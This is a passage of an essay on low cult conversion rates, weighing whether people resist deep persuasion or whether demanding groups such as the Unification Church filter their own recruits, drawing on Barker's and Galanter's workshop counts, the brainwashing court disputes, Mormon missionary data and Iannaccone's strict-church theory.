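# Why so few people join cults: resistance to persuasion, or selection by the groups themselves

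## What the recruitment figures show, and two ways to read them

New religious movements are the recently founded religious groups that most people call cults. Scholars use the longer name because "cult" is often an insult. The groups Westerners remember, such as the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement, the Children of God and Scientology, drew most of their attention in the 1970s, and nearly all were smaller than their fame suggested. The sociologist Eileen Barker (1986), reviewing the research in *Religious Movements*, thought it possible that a thousand or more such groups had appeared since the Second World War. Few had ever had more than a few thousand members, and many would not have had a hundred at any one time.

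Researchers found that about one in ten of the people who spent a weekend at a Unification Church workshop joined, and about one in twenty-five was still a full-time member two years later. Public fear of cults went well beyond what these figures supported. In November 1978 more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died by murder and suicide at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana. Many people at the time believed that cults had techniques that could turn almost anyone into a devotee. Two months after the deaths, a pollster asked residents of Washington, DC, about a list of movements that included one he had made up. One in ten claimed to have heard of the invented movement, Barker reports, and more than a quarter disliked it.

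Few people join cults. This may be because human minds resist deep persuasion, or because the groups ask for so much that they drive away everyone except the most willing. The difference matters outside the study of religion, and lately in arguments about artificial intelligence, because resistance to persuasion would protect people from any persuader, whereas heavy demands protect them only from groups that make such demands.

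### The Unification Church and its demands

Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church in Seoul in 1954 and sent missionaries to Japan and the West later in the decade. They made slow progress at first, and Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, thinks they may have had a couple of hundred converts by the end of the 1960s. The church became widely known only in the early 1970s, when Moon settled in the United States and toured the country giving speeches. Its Western recruits were mostly young, white, middle-class and well educated.

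A group's demand is how much it asks a person to give up or risk, including time, money and relationships. This church's demand was among the highest of any group. In *Living Divine Principle*, Barker describes full-time membership based on her fieldwork in British centres in 1976 and 1977. Members gave up their possessions and careers and worked sixteen hours a day or more, without pay or holidays. Much of the work was selling goods on the street. *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, Sexton's (1984) *Spectator* review of Barker's book on the church, lists peanuts, candles and dried-flower arrangements among these goods. Moon also chose his followers' spouses. Men gathered on one side of a large room and women on the other, Moon picked a pair, and the two stepped outside to decide whether to accept. Most did, and some couples had no language in common.

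Barker separates the groups that expected total commitment from groups such as est and Transcendental Meditation, which asked far less of a clientele looking for enlightenment or self-development. The most careful recruitment figures are for the Unification Church, one of the more demanding groups.

Members approached strangers in public places and invited them to a centre. Those who showed interest could go on to residential workshops of two, seven and then twenty-one days, followed by full-time membership. Barker's *In God's Name* describes the two-day workshop as a setting over which the church had almost complete control. Nobody came in from outside, guests had little chance to talk among themselves without a member present, and a member would probably accompany them even to the bathroom. Sexton, citing Barker's book, adds that the hosts flattered guests relentlessly and withheld important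 information about the church. In the United States, 18% of members admitted that they had not known whose church it was until after they joined. Guests on the first evening therefore often saw smaller demands than members faced a month later.

### What Barker and Galanter counted

It took Barker about two years to get access on terms she could accept. She wanted independent funding and a complete list of the British members, from which she could pick interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) describes how she followed more than a thousand people who signed up for the church's residential workshops in and around London in 1979. She also collected questionnaires. British Religion in Numbers, an online catalogue of surveys on religion, lists 224 members, 217 workshop attenders and 1,621 workshop applicants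 in her data for 1978 and 1979.

The strength of this design is that Barker began with everybody who turned up and followed what became of them. Other people writing about cult recruitment in those years tended to rely on former members, all of whom had by definition joined. Ninety percent of the people Barker followed did not join, and most of those who did left voluntarily within two years. According to Sexton, who gives the book's figures a little more exactly, 10% of the people who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later.

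Barker was testing the strong claim that the workshop by itself decides the outcome. If it did, every guest should become a member. A rate of 10% rules that out, but leaves open why the rate wasn't 2% or 40%. The workshop also wasn't strictly necessary for conversion, since Barker met a few members who had joined after reading Moon's scripture by themselves.

In a study published in 1980, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed a smaller group through the church's workshops in the United States. Of the 104 guests, 71% left after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Barker calls his results "remarkably similar" to hers. Nine percent of 104 is only nine people, so from sampling error alone the true rate could be from about 5% to 16%, but the agreement with a London sample roughly ten times as large is reassuring.

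Galanter's numbers also show that most of the loss came early. The guests who went home after the weekend were turning down another week of lectures, not yet a life of street selling and an arranged marriage. Some may have guessed where the lectures led, and a week away from work or college is a real sacrifice. But the demands of full membership cannot have been the only thing that put people off, unless they could already foresee those demands.

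### Where later accounts disagree

Barker's figures are widely cited, but they differ a little between sources. The economist Laurence Iannaccone, whose theory of strict churches is discussed below, gives the highest upper limit for early joining. In *The Market for Martyrs*, Iannaccone (2006) writes that fewer than 25% of the people at two-day retreats joined for more than a week and that 5% were full-time members a year later. Lower figures appear in *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, a collection of excerpts that the essayist Gwern Branwen put online. It reproduces a 1994 magazine article by Bob and Gretchen Passantino, who cite a handbook that Barker published in 1989. They write that 8% joined for more than a week and less than 4% were still members in 1981.

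Most of these figures are consistent. A group that has 5% of its weekend guests left after one year can easily have 4% left after two. The gap between 8% and 10% is small and could come from slightly different definitions of joining. Iannaccone's 25% is harder to reconcile. It is an upper bound, so it doesn't contradict the others, but "fewer than 25%" would be an odd way to describe a rate of 10%. Barker herself reported in both 1986 and 2011 that 90% did not join, and her figure should be preferred. The 25% may refer to people who stayed on for the seven-day workshop, since 29% of Galanter's guests went on after the weekend, but Iannaccone doesn't break the number down.

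The accounts also differ on people who only visited a centre. Iannaccone says that fewer than one in 200 of them were in the movement two years later. Barker, in a passage from her 1989 handbook quoted in *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, says that at least 999 out of every 1,000 visitors from 1979 were outside the church by the mid-1980s. The dates explain at least part of the difference, because Barker counted several years later and notes in the same passage that the number of continuing members from 1979 had kept falling. Both figures are upper limits on the share who were members, so the true shares could be lower.

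Suppose that nearly everyone who stayed had come through a workshop. If about 4% of workshop guests and fewer than 0.5% of centre visitors remained after two years, then at most about one visitor in eight went to a workshop. So at least seven in eight visitors had dropped out before Barker's thousand people attended their first lecture.

### How the starting group changes the rate

From here on, "conversion rate" means the share of a stated starting group who become members for a stated time. The choice of group and length of membership greatly affects the rate. The rows below all describe the same church in roughly the same years.

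| Starting group | What counts as success | Share | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to a centre in 1979 | Still a member in the mid-1980s | At most 0.1% | Barker's 1989 handbook, in *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* |
| Visitors to a centre | In the movement two years later | Under 0.5% | Iannaccone |
| Weekend guests, London | Full-time member two years later | About 4% | Sexton |
| Weekend guests, United States | Joined | 9% | Galanter |
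| Weekend guests, London | Joined for more than a week | 10% | Sexton |
| Guests who went on after the weekend, United States | Joined | About 31% | Calculated from Galanter |
| People who joined for more than a week, London | Full-time member two years later | About 40% | Calculated from Sexton |

Without lying, one could quote the top row to show that the church was hopeless at recruiting, or the bottom two to show that it was frighteningly good. Each stage of recruitment lost the people who were least interested, so the later one starts counting, the more willing the starting group is and the better the church looks.

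Figures for other movements need the same care. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, reports that more than 57,000 young people had joined The Family, formerly the Children of God, over 25 years, but that it had only about 3,000 adult members at the time of writing. That is about 5%, which should be compared with the 40% in the bottom row rather than the 4% from London, because Richardson's starting group is people who had already joined. His joiners also had up to 25 years in which to leave, rather than two. Some of the 3,000 were presumably not converts, since Barker's *New Religious Movements* says that two-thirds of The Family's membership belonged to its second or third generation, though many of those must have been children.

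*Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* also includes an amateur estimate for Scientology from 2000. It divides 150,000 active members by 8 million people "exposed" over fifty years to get a retention rate of just under 2%. This estimate is not very reliable because, as Barker points out, Scientology counts everyone who ever took one of its courses as a Scientologist, including people who have since become bitter critics.

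Chagnon, in *Religion and Identity*, reports a Quebec survey in which 5.4% of the whole population was taking part, or had at some time taken part, in one of the movements of Eastern inspiration. That is more than ten times the share of centre visitors who stayed with the Unification Church for two years, even though the Quebec population includes people no recruiter ever approached. The Quebec figure is higher because it covers many movements, sets no minimum time, and includes anyone who ever took part. Some of these people may have given up everything for a guru, but taking part can involve much less commitment.

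Turnover also makes a movement look bigger than it is. Barker estimates that 30,000 or more people may have passed through the Unification Church in the West during the 1970s, although it never had more than 10,000 full-time members there at once. When she said on British radio that the country had fewer than 150 Moonies, many angry listeners complained to the station, and the chair of an anti-cult group protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, because hundreds could have joined and most of them left. At the rates Barker reports, a London workshop programme with a thousand guests a year would produce about a hundred new members, about forty of whom would stay for two years.

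### Conversion, compliance and the two readings

Conversion here means a lasting change of commitment and way of life. Compliance means doing what someone asks, whether or not one's beliefs or loyalties change. Accepting a leaflet is compliance, and so is giving up a weekend to hear lectures. Before the count began, all of Barker's thousand guests had complied with a request that many people would refuse, so the church had already succeeded with them in that limited sense.

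People can comply without converting, even under heavy pressure. Richardson notes that early research on Communist "thought reform" of prisoners found that the methods could change behaviour for a while but generally did little more. In the Unification figures, the line between compliance and conversion falls somewhere between the 10% and the 4%. Someone who moved in, sold flowers for three weeks and then went home had done far more than sign a petition, but their way of life had not changed for good. Anyone who cites the 10% as a conversion rate is including many people who complied with heavy demands but did not convert.

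On the resistance reading, conversion rates are low because people are hard to persuade deeply. The weekend workshop gave the persuaders nearly ideal conditions, with curious guests, no competing voices, constant attention and two full days, yet nine in ten guests did not join. In its strong form, this reading implies a persuasion ceiling, a limit on how far even the most skilled persuader can move people by communication. People usually make this argument against the idea that cults brainwash their members.

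On the selectivity reading, conversion rates are low because the groups demand so much that only the committed join. In Iannaccone's theory, a group might want this because strict rules keep out people who would enjoy what the members produce but contribute little. The 4% then reflects how much the group asked of recruits. If the same hosts had spent the same weekend asking for ten pounds a month, half the guests might have agreed. Some critics of the movement have found 4% remarkably high, given that these people committed their whole lives after such a short recruitment.

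Both readings could be true, since people could be hard to persuade and the groups could also demand a lot of their members. But the readings imply different outcomes if the groups demanded less or if a better persuader came along, and we can't infer either outcome from a conversion rate alone.

### Why one rate cannot decide between them

A simple threshold model makes the difficulty plain. It is an illustration and not a fit to anybody's data. Give each person in the starting group a prior willingness to join, *w*, and let it follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Persuasion adds an amount *p* to everyone's willingness. The group's demand, on the same scale, is *d*. A person joins if

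*w* + *p* > *d*

and so the share who join is 1 − Φ(*d* − *p*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

If the demand is 2.33 and there is no persuasion, 1% of people join. Persuasion worth 0.5, or half a standard deviation, raises the share to about 3.4%. An observer who sees more than 96% of the guests go home might well conclude that persuasion hardly works. If the demand is only 0.5, 31% join without persuasion and 50% join with the same amount of it. The same persuasion therefore adds 2.4 percentage points when the demand is high and 19 when it is low, although the persuader's skill and the people's minds are the same in both cases. The difference comes from the shape of the distribution. Persuasion changes the decision only of people who were just short of the threshold, and there are many such people near the middle of a normal distribution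 and very few in the tail.

Measuring persuasion's effect as a ratio reverses the comparison. Persuasion more than triples the membership of the demanding group and raises that of the undemanding one by about 60%. So the claim that persuasion had a small effect depends on whether one measures it in percentage points or as a ratio.

If we run the model backwards, a rate of 4% implies only that *d* − *p* is about 1.75. The demand might be 1.75 and persuasion might have no effect, or the demand might be 3.75 and persuasion might lower it by 2 standard deviations. That would be an enormous effect, enough to raise the share of people who grant a request from 16% to 84%. On the resistance reading *p* is small, and on the selectivity reading *d* is large, but a single rate is compatible with any mixture of the two.

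The starting group makes this rate hard to interpret too. If only the most willing eighth of centre visitors go on to a workshop, and 0.5% of all visitors were always going to join and stay, then all of those joiners are in that eighth. They make up 4% of the workshop guests, which matches the London figure, even if the workshop has no effect on anybody. The headline rate alone therefore can't rule out that the workshops did nothing, though nobody should believe that.

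The model is too simple in two important ways. Everyone in it sees the demand clearly and is exposed to the same amount of persuasion. In fact, the Unification Church hid part of the demand, and some guests were surely charmed while others were repelled. Adding these complications would make the problem worse, because there would be more unknowns to estimate from the same single rate.

Cases where the persuader varies and the demand stays fixed, or the reverse, could separate the two readings. The church's own workshop sequence doesn't provide them. Between the two-day and the twenty-one-day workshop, the hours of persuasion and the commitment in view both increased, and the less willing guests had already left, so all the terms of the model changed together. A cleaner test would have persuaders of very different skill ask similar people for the same thing. If they all got about the same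 answer, that would favour resistance. Alternatively, one persuader could ask similar people for different things, from a signature to a change of life. A steep fall in agreement as the requests grew would show that demand matters, but not that persuasion does, because plenty of people will sign a petition without being persuaded. To show that persuasion matters, the test would also need a group that gets the same requests without any persuasion.

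## The case that people resist deep persuasion

The scholars who first treated low conversion rates as evidence of resistance were defending the converts. In the 1970s and 1980s, many American parents believed that a new religious movement had taken away their child's ability to choose. Some hired deprogrammers, who kidnapped adult members and held them until they renounced the group. To get legal backing for this, parents had to show that their children had not joined freely. Most sociologists who studied the movements thought the converts had joined freely. They argued that methods as powerful as the parents feared would have worked far better. Even with full-time recruiters and days of uninterrupted contact, they said, the groups failed with nearly everyone and then lost most of the people they did convert.

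### The brainwashing dispute

The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" to Western readers in 1951 to describe what Chinese communists did to their prisoners. In the late 1970s the psychologist Margaret Singer applied the idea to religious recruits who were not imprisoned, and the sociologist Richard Ofshe later made similar arguments. Richardson (1993), in *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions*, calls this the second generation of the theory. In this version, recruiters used affection, guilt and group pressure instead of physical force, and Singer held that these worked better. Much of the public believed something similar. In a survey of 1,000 New Yorkers before Moon's trial for tax evasion, 43% said that it takes brainwashing to move someone from organised religion to a cult.

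*Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith* (Allen, 1998) describes how courts treated the theory. David Molko and Tracy Leal joined the Unification Church in Northern California after recruiters invited them to communal dinners without saying who the hosts were. They learned the church's name only well into a training programme in a remote area. After deprogramming they sued, and their lawyers hired Singer to testify. In 1988 the California Supreme Court ruled that a jury could hear such experts, and the church settled. Two years later a federal judge in another Californian case refused to admit testimony from Singer and Ofshe because the scientific community had resisted their thesis.

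Their opponents relied heavily on the counts. Barker told Allen that the movements were worse at keeping members than other social groups: "They'd like to brainwash them, but they can't." The sociologist David Bromley added that hardly any recruits lasted more than two years. He also found it odd that groups with such different origins and leaders would all have discovered the same secret technique at almost the same time. Richardson argued that brainwashing ought to work best on the uneducated, whereas these movements drew many affluent and well-educated people. His argument was weaker, because nobody had shown that a degree protects people from group pressure.

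Some later accounts overstate how decisive the outcome was. Iannaccone writes that researchers had discredited brainwashing so thoroughly by the mid-1980s that two scholarly associations agreed to sign a court brief against it. According to Allen, the executive director of one of them, the American Sociological Association, signed without asking its board, which then voted to remove the association's name. The other, the Society for the Scientific Study of Religion, resolved in 1990 that the question needed more research. Both camps also had money at stake. Singer and Ofshe earned fees as expert witnesses, while Barker, Bromley, Richardson and Stark had attended conferences that the movements subsidised.

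The financial interests matter less than one might expect, because the two camps hardly disagreed about the numbers. Critics of the movements quoted Barker's 4% as readily as her allies did. Testimony was a much less reliable guide. Richardson cites research which found that people who had gone through deprogramming often adopted the deprogrammers' view that a cult had brainwashed them. More generally, CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, writes in *twist how beliefs may come and go* that how and why people leave a group affects the story they later tell about it.

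### Prisoners in Korea and China

Singer and Ofshe drew on studies of communist indoctrination by the psychologist Edgar Schein and the psychiatrist Robert Lifton. If the theory held anywhere, it should have held there, because the captors controlled food, sleep, company and information for far longer than a weekend.

Schein judged the Chinese programme for prisoners of the Korean War to be a relative failure "considering the effort devoted to it", in a passage that *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* quotes at second hand. Anthony and Robbins (2004) report in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements* that Hinkle and Wolff reached a related finding in a 1956 review of the prisoner data. The prisoners who adopted their captors' ideas, rather than only complying under force, had been somewhat sympathetic to those ideas from the start.

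Lifton studied 40 people who had been through thought reform in China. Nearly all the Westerners among them had complied without converting. They confessed because their survival depended on it. Lifton wrote at length about two apparent converts, a missionary's daughter and a Jesuit, whom he called Miss Darrow and Father Simon. Even they had changed only some of their convictions. Both were prone to guilt and had a lifelong habit of all-or-nothing commitment. Father Simon had committed himself in turn to Catholicism, American know-how and Chinese life before Chinese communism.

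This is better evidence than the workshop counts in one respect, because nobody volunteers to be a prisoner, so the persuaders were not starting with curious people who had selected themselves. The samples were tiny, though. Richardson notes that Lifton gave detailed information on only 11 of his 40 subjects, and that Schein's original work drew on 15 American civilians. The captors were also at a disadvantage, since they wanted people to embrace the cause of an enemy who was threatening to kill them. We can infer little from their failure about a persuader whom people like. Singer's claim that affection works better than force could still be true, but the prison studies could not supply the evidence she needed for it.

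Gwern Branwen draws the much broader conclusion from this record that brainwashing, as people usually understand it, "does not exist or is of almost zero effectiveness". His notes on the subject began as work for the Singularity Institute (SIAI), an early organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. One of his arguments is that if cults had kept the people they recruited, exponential growth would have let them dominate the world long ago.

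Some arithmetic shows how much this argument can prove. Steven Hassan, a former Unification Church member who became a well-known critic of cults, said the church pressed every member to bring in one new member a month (his recollections are in Branwen's notes). Applied Unificationism's *Evangelical, Congregational and Blessed* (2015), an insider's history, puts the American church at 300 full-time workers in 1971. If they and all their recruits had met the target and nobody had left, the church would have absorbed the whole population of the United States within 20 months. They fell far short. But Hassan himself brought in two people in his first three months, which the Passantinos treat as a feeble result. If every member had done as well and stayed, the church would have tripled in size every three months.

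The church did grow respectably, from three missionaries in 1959 to those 300 workers, or about 47% a year. (Applied Unificationism gives "over 150%", probably because each year's membership was roughly 150% of the last.) A church can grow that fast even if nearly everyone says no, provided its members approach enough people. Branwen's argument therefore shows that the movements kept and multiplied their recruits far more slowly than people feared, but not how hard any one person was to persuade. His conclusion about AI is that anyone who wanted to control uploaded human minds (minds copied onto computers) could not simply apply the classic brainwashing methods, because those methods don't work. This is a narrower claim than that persuasion has a ceiling.

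### Friends, prior commitments and checking what one hears

The best-known explanation of who joins and who doesn't comes from a study of the Unification Church's first years in America. In *Becoming a World Saver* (1965), Lofland and Stark studied a group of about a dozen young adults who had moved from Oregon to San Francisco with Young Oon Kim, the church's first missionary in the United States. Kim had tried lectures and press releases, and the group later tried radio spots and public meetings, but according to Iannaccone, none of these produced a convert. The first three members were neighbours who befriended Kim after she rented a room from one of them. Some of their husbands followed, then the husbands' friends from work. When Lofland and Stark arrived, the group had never converted a stranger.

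Many people spent time with the Unification Church, liked what they heard and never joined. Nearly all of them had close ties to outsiders who disapproved. Those who did join were often new to San Francisco and far from their families. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, quoted in Vridar's *How Religious Cults and Terrorist Groups Attract Members* (2015), likewise write that weak attachments outside the church predicted who would finally join.

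Supporters of the resistance reading count these ties as a defence against persuasion, and sometimes they must be. A sceptical brother can point out what the lecturer left out. But a recruit might also be wholly convinced by the lectures and stay away because joining would devastate his mother. Putting relationships at risk is part of what a group demands, and Iannaccone himself describes friendship with members as reducing what a recruit gives up socially by joining. The same observation therefore fits both readings.

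There is a little evidence on whether outside ties hold people back more by supplying counter-arguments or because joining could mean losing those ties. Lofland and Stark listed seven conditions for a full conversion, from long-standing personal tension to the weakening of ties outside the group. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the list on the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement. Snow took part in its activities for a year and a half, and the pair also coded 504 testimonies from its newspaper. They concluded that only an emotional bond with a believer and intensive contact with members were essential, and that cutting outside ties was not. Nichiren Shoshu was not a communal group, so its members had less reason to choose between the movement and their families. If outside ties worked mainly by supplying counter-arguments,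 they should have held people back here too. They mattered less than in the movement Lofland and Stark studied, which suggests that they work partly because people don't want to lose them, though a comparison of two movements can't settle the question.

People also have commitments of their own before they meet a recruiter. Mormon missionaries who called on Kim's group got on warmly with several of its members but were not at all tempted to join. The group soon learned that church socials were a waste of its time, and did better among people with no firm religion. Anthony and Robbins describe the sociologist Robert Wuthnow's analysis of a random-sample survey from the San Francisco Bay Area in the early 1970s. Among respondents who scored high on knowledge of new religions, liberal social attitudes and freedom to experiment (being young, single and mobile), seven in eight were attracted to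 Eastern groups and half had taken part in one. Among people with very low scores, as few as 5% were attracted. Unhappiness alone made little difference. Attending a yoga class takes far less commitment than full-time membership of a church, but the survey shows how unevenly people's willingness was spread before anyone tried to recruit them.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people evolved to check what others tell them, because listeners who believed everything would have lost out to liars until nobody gained by listening. People compare a message with what they already believe, weigh any arguments that come with it, and ask whether the speaker is competent and means them well. Mercier thinks that people too tired or distracted to check a message properly usually fall back on what they already believed, so he rejects the common idea that they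 are easier to convert.

Mercier's account fits the prison studies well, since an exhausted captive has good reason to distrust his captor. It also explains why strangers with a peculiar doctrine fail to persuade people. But a persuader can pass the checks Mercier describes. Someone with good arguments, or someone the listener trusts, should do better than a stranger with neither, and on his account listeners are right to respond this way. Mercier gives a reason to expect most attempts at deep persuasion to fail, but not to expect them all to fail equally, and something like that would have to be true for the level the cults reached to be a ceiling.

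The resistance explanation is weaker still if people join a group before they come to believe its doctrine. Juvenile Instructor, a blog on Mormon history, quotes Stark's observation that converts tend not to become very attached to the doctrines of a new faith until after they have converted. In *Networks and Religion*, Everton reports Stark's conclusion, from his work with Lofland, that converts mostly align their religious behaviour with that of their friends and family and are not primarily looking for an ideology. If so, two days of lectures on Moon's theology tested one of the weaker ways to change someone's mind. A person who can find the flaws in any lecture may still go to dinner, make friends, help out at weekends and find a year later that the doctrine seems reasonable. Checking claims as they arrive protects people much less against this gradual change.

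### The critics' replies

In a 1998 reply to the Passantinos, the critics who found 4% remarkably high compared it with the response at rallies held by the American evangelist Billy Graham. Only about 1% of the audience there answered the altar call, the invitation to come forward and commit themselves to Christ. Those people then went home to their families and jobs, whereas the 4% became full-time members.

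However, the two starting groups differ. Anyone could go to a stadium for an evening, and many who did were presumably churchgoers who saw no need to come forward. Barker's guests had agreed to give up a weekend, which most visitors to a centre never did. Counting from all centre visitors gives a rate under 0.5%, lower than Graham's 1%. The critics have a stronger argument about the size of the request, because in the threshold model persuasion can be strong even when few people agree to so extreme a demand.

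The same critics argued that one should judge influence by its effect on the people it catches. They wrote that most fish may swim through a net, but nobody concludes that the net isn't there. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that real mind control would have to work on everybody. Singer never claimed that it worked on everybody, and she accepted that its effects were not permanent. But the critics also defined mind control by the conditions a group sets up, whatever the results, so no conversion rate could count against them.

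Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist at Rutgers University who had lived in many religious communes, had a more testable idea. Allen reports that he thought Singer and Ofshe had applied brainwashing to the wrong stage of membership. He said it can begin only after a member is fully committed, which usually takes months or years. In his view, brainwashing explains why members stay, rather than how groups recruit them. As evidence, he pointed out that some groups make it hard to leave, through shunning, loss of property and parental rights, and veiled threats. He admitted that he could not prove that brainwashing took place, and asked only that sociologists test the idea before dismissing it.

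If Zablocki is right, the workshop figures are irrelevant, and so is much of the early turnover, because people who left within a few months had not reached the stage that interested him. The useful figure would be the rate of leaving among long-standing members. Stark and the sociologist William Bainbridge came close to measuring this in a study of a doomsday group, which Everton summarises in *Networks and Religion*. Of the members who were direct kin of the leaders, 14% left, compared with 25% of those related only to those kin, such as in-laws, and about two-thirds of those with no relatives in the group. They had all heard the same prophecy from the same leaders, so the teaching alone can't explain why some stayed and others left.

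Losing one's family is the kind of exit cost Zablocki had in mind, but someone who stays to keep his family may no longer believe the prophecy. Exit costs can keep members compliant for years after they stop believing. They could therefore sustain a group even if persuasion could not change people very much, which makes long membership poor evidence that people can be deeply persuaded.

### Whether a low rate implies a ceiling

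If recruitment had a ceiling near the rates the cults achieved, better persuaders and better ways of approaching people would not raise the rate for the same demand. The closest support in the Unification record is that the London and American workshops had similar rates, even though different hosts made the same request. But those hosts belonged to one church and ran the same kind of workshop, so they may have been about equally good at recruiting.

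The Unification Church's camp at Boonville, in northern California, had a reputation for being more effective at recruiting. Langone (2005), a psychologist on the critics' side, says that its methods fitted the brainwashing model far better than any other group's, mainly because they were "systematic and relatively effective". He suggests that the camp may have been an extreme even within the church, and mentions that some English members thought their American counterparts were fanatics. The New York Review of Books quotes a recruit named Chris, who spent weeks at Boonville without being told that the farm belonged to Moon's church. He describes long discussions about saving mankind, group games, a camp cheer, and hot chocolate and brownies for everyone who lined up like "good heavenly children".

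Boonville would be a good test if anyone could measure its conversion rate, but Langone doesn't give one. Its reputation also partly reflects who was talking about it. In one early survey of 426 former cult members, 44% had belonged to the Unification Church and about 70% had been through deprogramming. In Langone's later survey of some 300 people from 101 groups, only 5% came from the Unification Church and 13% had been deprogrammed. He thinks the early parents' organisations pictured every cult as another Boonville because so many of their children had been there. Even a much higher conversion rate would have two explanations besides the recruiters' skill. The church was concentrating on college students at the time, so its guests may have been freer than most people to change their lives. Chris also didn't know what he was joining, so he saw only part of what would be demanded of him.

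The Mormon church kept much better records. Stark and Bainbridge obtained data for all its missionaries in Washington state in 1976 and 1977, and published the results in 1980. *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* (Everton 2013) gives their figures for several ways of reaching people, and *The Basis of Mormon Success* (Stark 1998) repeats the lowest and the highest. The last column below converts each rate into the units of the threshold model, showing how many standard deviations the average person reached that way fell short of joining.

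| How the missionaries met the person | Share who converted | Shortfall of the average person |
|---|---|---|
| Door-to-door call | 0.1% | 3.1 |
| Referral by a Mormon whom the missionaries did not name | 7% | 1.5 |
| Referral by a Mormon whom the missionaries named | 8% | 1.4 |
| Meeting in the home of a Mormon friend or relative | About 50% | 0 |

The church expected the same of all these converts, including tithing and many hours of unpaid work, however they first met the missionaries. The missionaries were also the same, yet the best route produced 500 times as many converts per contact as the worst. The door-to-door rate therefore greatly understates how far Mormons could persuade people.

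Much of this gap reflects who the missionaries reached, and the unnamed referrals are the clearest evidence. The person who opened the door did not know that a friend had suggested the visit, yet the rate was 70 times that of an ordinary cold call. Members must have been sending missionaries to people who were already much more receptive than average. Naming the friend added only one percentage point. In the model's units, the difference between a cold call and an unnamed referral is about half the difference between a cold call and a meeting in a friend's living room.

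The jump from 8% to 50% is harder to divide between persuasion and selection. A friend in the room vouches for the missionaries and makes the meeting feel normal, which is a kind of persuasion. But someone who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house has usually shown an interest already. Stark says that missionaries often come in only after friends or relatives have brought a person to "a serious level of interest". Selection could even explain the entire gap. If one household in 1,000 was ready to convert and friendship changed nobody's mind, members would have had to invite no more than about one acquaintance in 500, and to choose almost perfectly. That is more plausible than it sounds, because friends who keep asking about the church more or less volunteer themselves.

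But that friend's curiosity often came from knowing Mormons. Everton describes an article in the church's official magazine that told members to build close friendships with non-Mormons, and at first to play down religion or avoid the subject. The apparent selection when the missionaries arrive may therefore be the result of months of patient influence by someone else. The missionary records begin with the missionaries' contact, so they leave out friendships that never led to one. This means the 50% figure doesn't show how often a Mormon who befriends a neighbour ends up with a convert. To find that out, someone would have to assign friends and strangers to people at random, as later experiments with AI persuaders do, and no missionary programme could easily do that.

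Not every movement can recruit through friends. Everton reports that David Snow and his colleagues compared how a range of movements found their members, and all but the Hare Krishna movement recruited more than half of them through relatives and friends. The Hare Krishna movement required its members to cut their ties with outsiders. Members who obeyed had no friends left to invite, so they had to approach strangers in public places, with poor results. Everton thinks this is why the movement stayed so small.

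## The case that demanding groups filter their own recruits

The Hare Krishna ban on outside ties cut the movement off from its best source of recruits, but the ban makes sense if the movement was better off without most of the people it lost. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and stigma*, argued that rational members can gain from bizarre prohibitions and self-sacrifice because these demands drive away free-riders, who take from a group and give little back. He meant the argument to cover cults, communes and ordinary churches alike, and he did not assume that religious people have special motives.

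### Kelley's observation

Iannaccone was trying to explain why Methodists, Presbyterians and Episcopalians were losing members while stricter churches were growing, a pattern that Dean Kelley, a researcher at the National Council of Churches, had pointed out in 1972. Most people had expected modern Americans to prefer an open-minded religion. Christianity Today's *Tell Me Again* (2004) quotes Kelley's remark that churches with "seemingly outmoded theology" and strict demands had grown as fast as the population or faster.

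Kelley's publisher called the book *Why Conservative Churches Are Growing*. According to a blog post, *why evangelical churches thrive* (2011), Kelley would have preferred "Why Strict Churches Are Strong", because he thought strictness was what mattered and that a liberal church could be strict too. Kelley himself thought strict churches were strong because they were better at giving their members' lives meaning.

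In a 1994 paper that borrowed Kelley's preferred title, the economist Iannaccone asked why strict churches' demands didn't put people off. Giving up coffee or growing side curls produces nothing anyone else can enjoy, so a rival church should be able to offer the same worship without such rules and take the strict church's members.

### How a useless cost can be useful

A congregation provides club goods, which are benefits that members produce together and can keep from outsiders. A rousing hymn needs a roomful of people who sing, and a member who falls ill needs others who will cook and drive. Each member gets more from a service when the others put more into it.

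Members also have a reason to contribute less than they receive, since someone who mumbles through the hymns still hears everyone else singing. In theory the church could charge him for that, or pay the enthusiasts, but nobody can measure fervour. So some members free-ride, the singing gets weaker, and the committed members find the church less worth their time.

Carvalho (2018), in *Religious Clubs*, gives the Summer of Love as an example. In 1967 students squatted in San Francisco's Haight-Ashbury district, played music in the park and gave away food, clothing and medical care. When they returned the next year, they were joined by people who wanted the free food and rent but had no interest in the movement, and the community collapsed. A crowded neighbourhood full of squatters presumably had other problems too, so the story is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

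A church can't see commitment directly, so it can make membership depend on what people visibly wear, eat and drink. Iannaccone defined strictness as the degree to which a group limits, and so makes harder, what its members do outside it. A shaved head, for example, makes it harder to find a job or a date. Such rules burden half-hearted members the most, because they spend most of their time outside the group, and so they leave. Carvalho calls this screening. The rules also affect the people who stay, through what Carvalho calls substitution. A member who can't drink has less fun at the office party and so has less reason to miss the prayer meeting for it.

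Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, writes out a version of Iannaccone's model. A member's utility, or overall satisfaction, is

*U* = (*d*₁*S*^β + *d*₂*K*^β)^(1/β)

Here *S* is satisfaction from secular life and *K* is satisfaction from religion. The weights *d*₁ and *d*₂ are how much the person cares about each, and β sets how easily one can make up for the other. If β is 1 they are perfect substitutes, and the lower β is, the more a person needs some of both. Religious satisfaction depends in turn on

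*K* = *R*^α × *Q*^(1−α)

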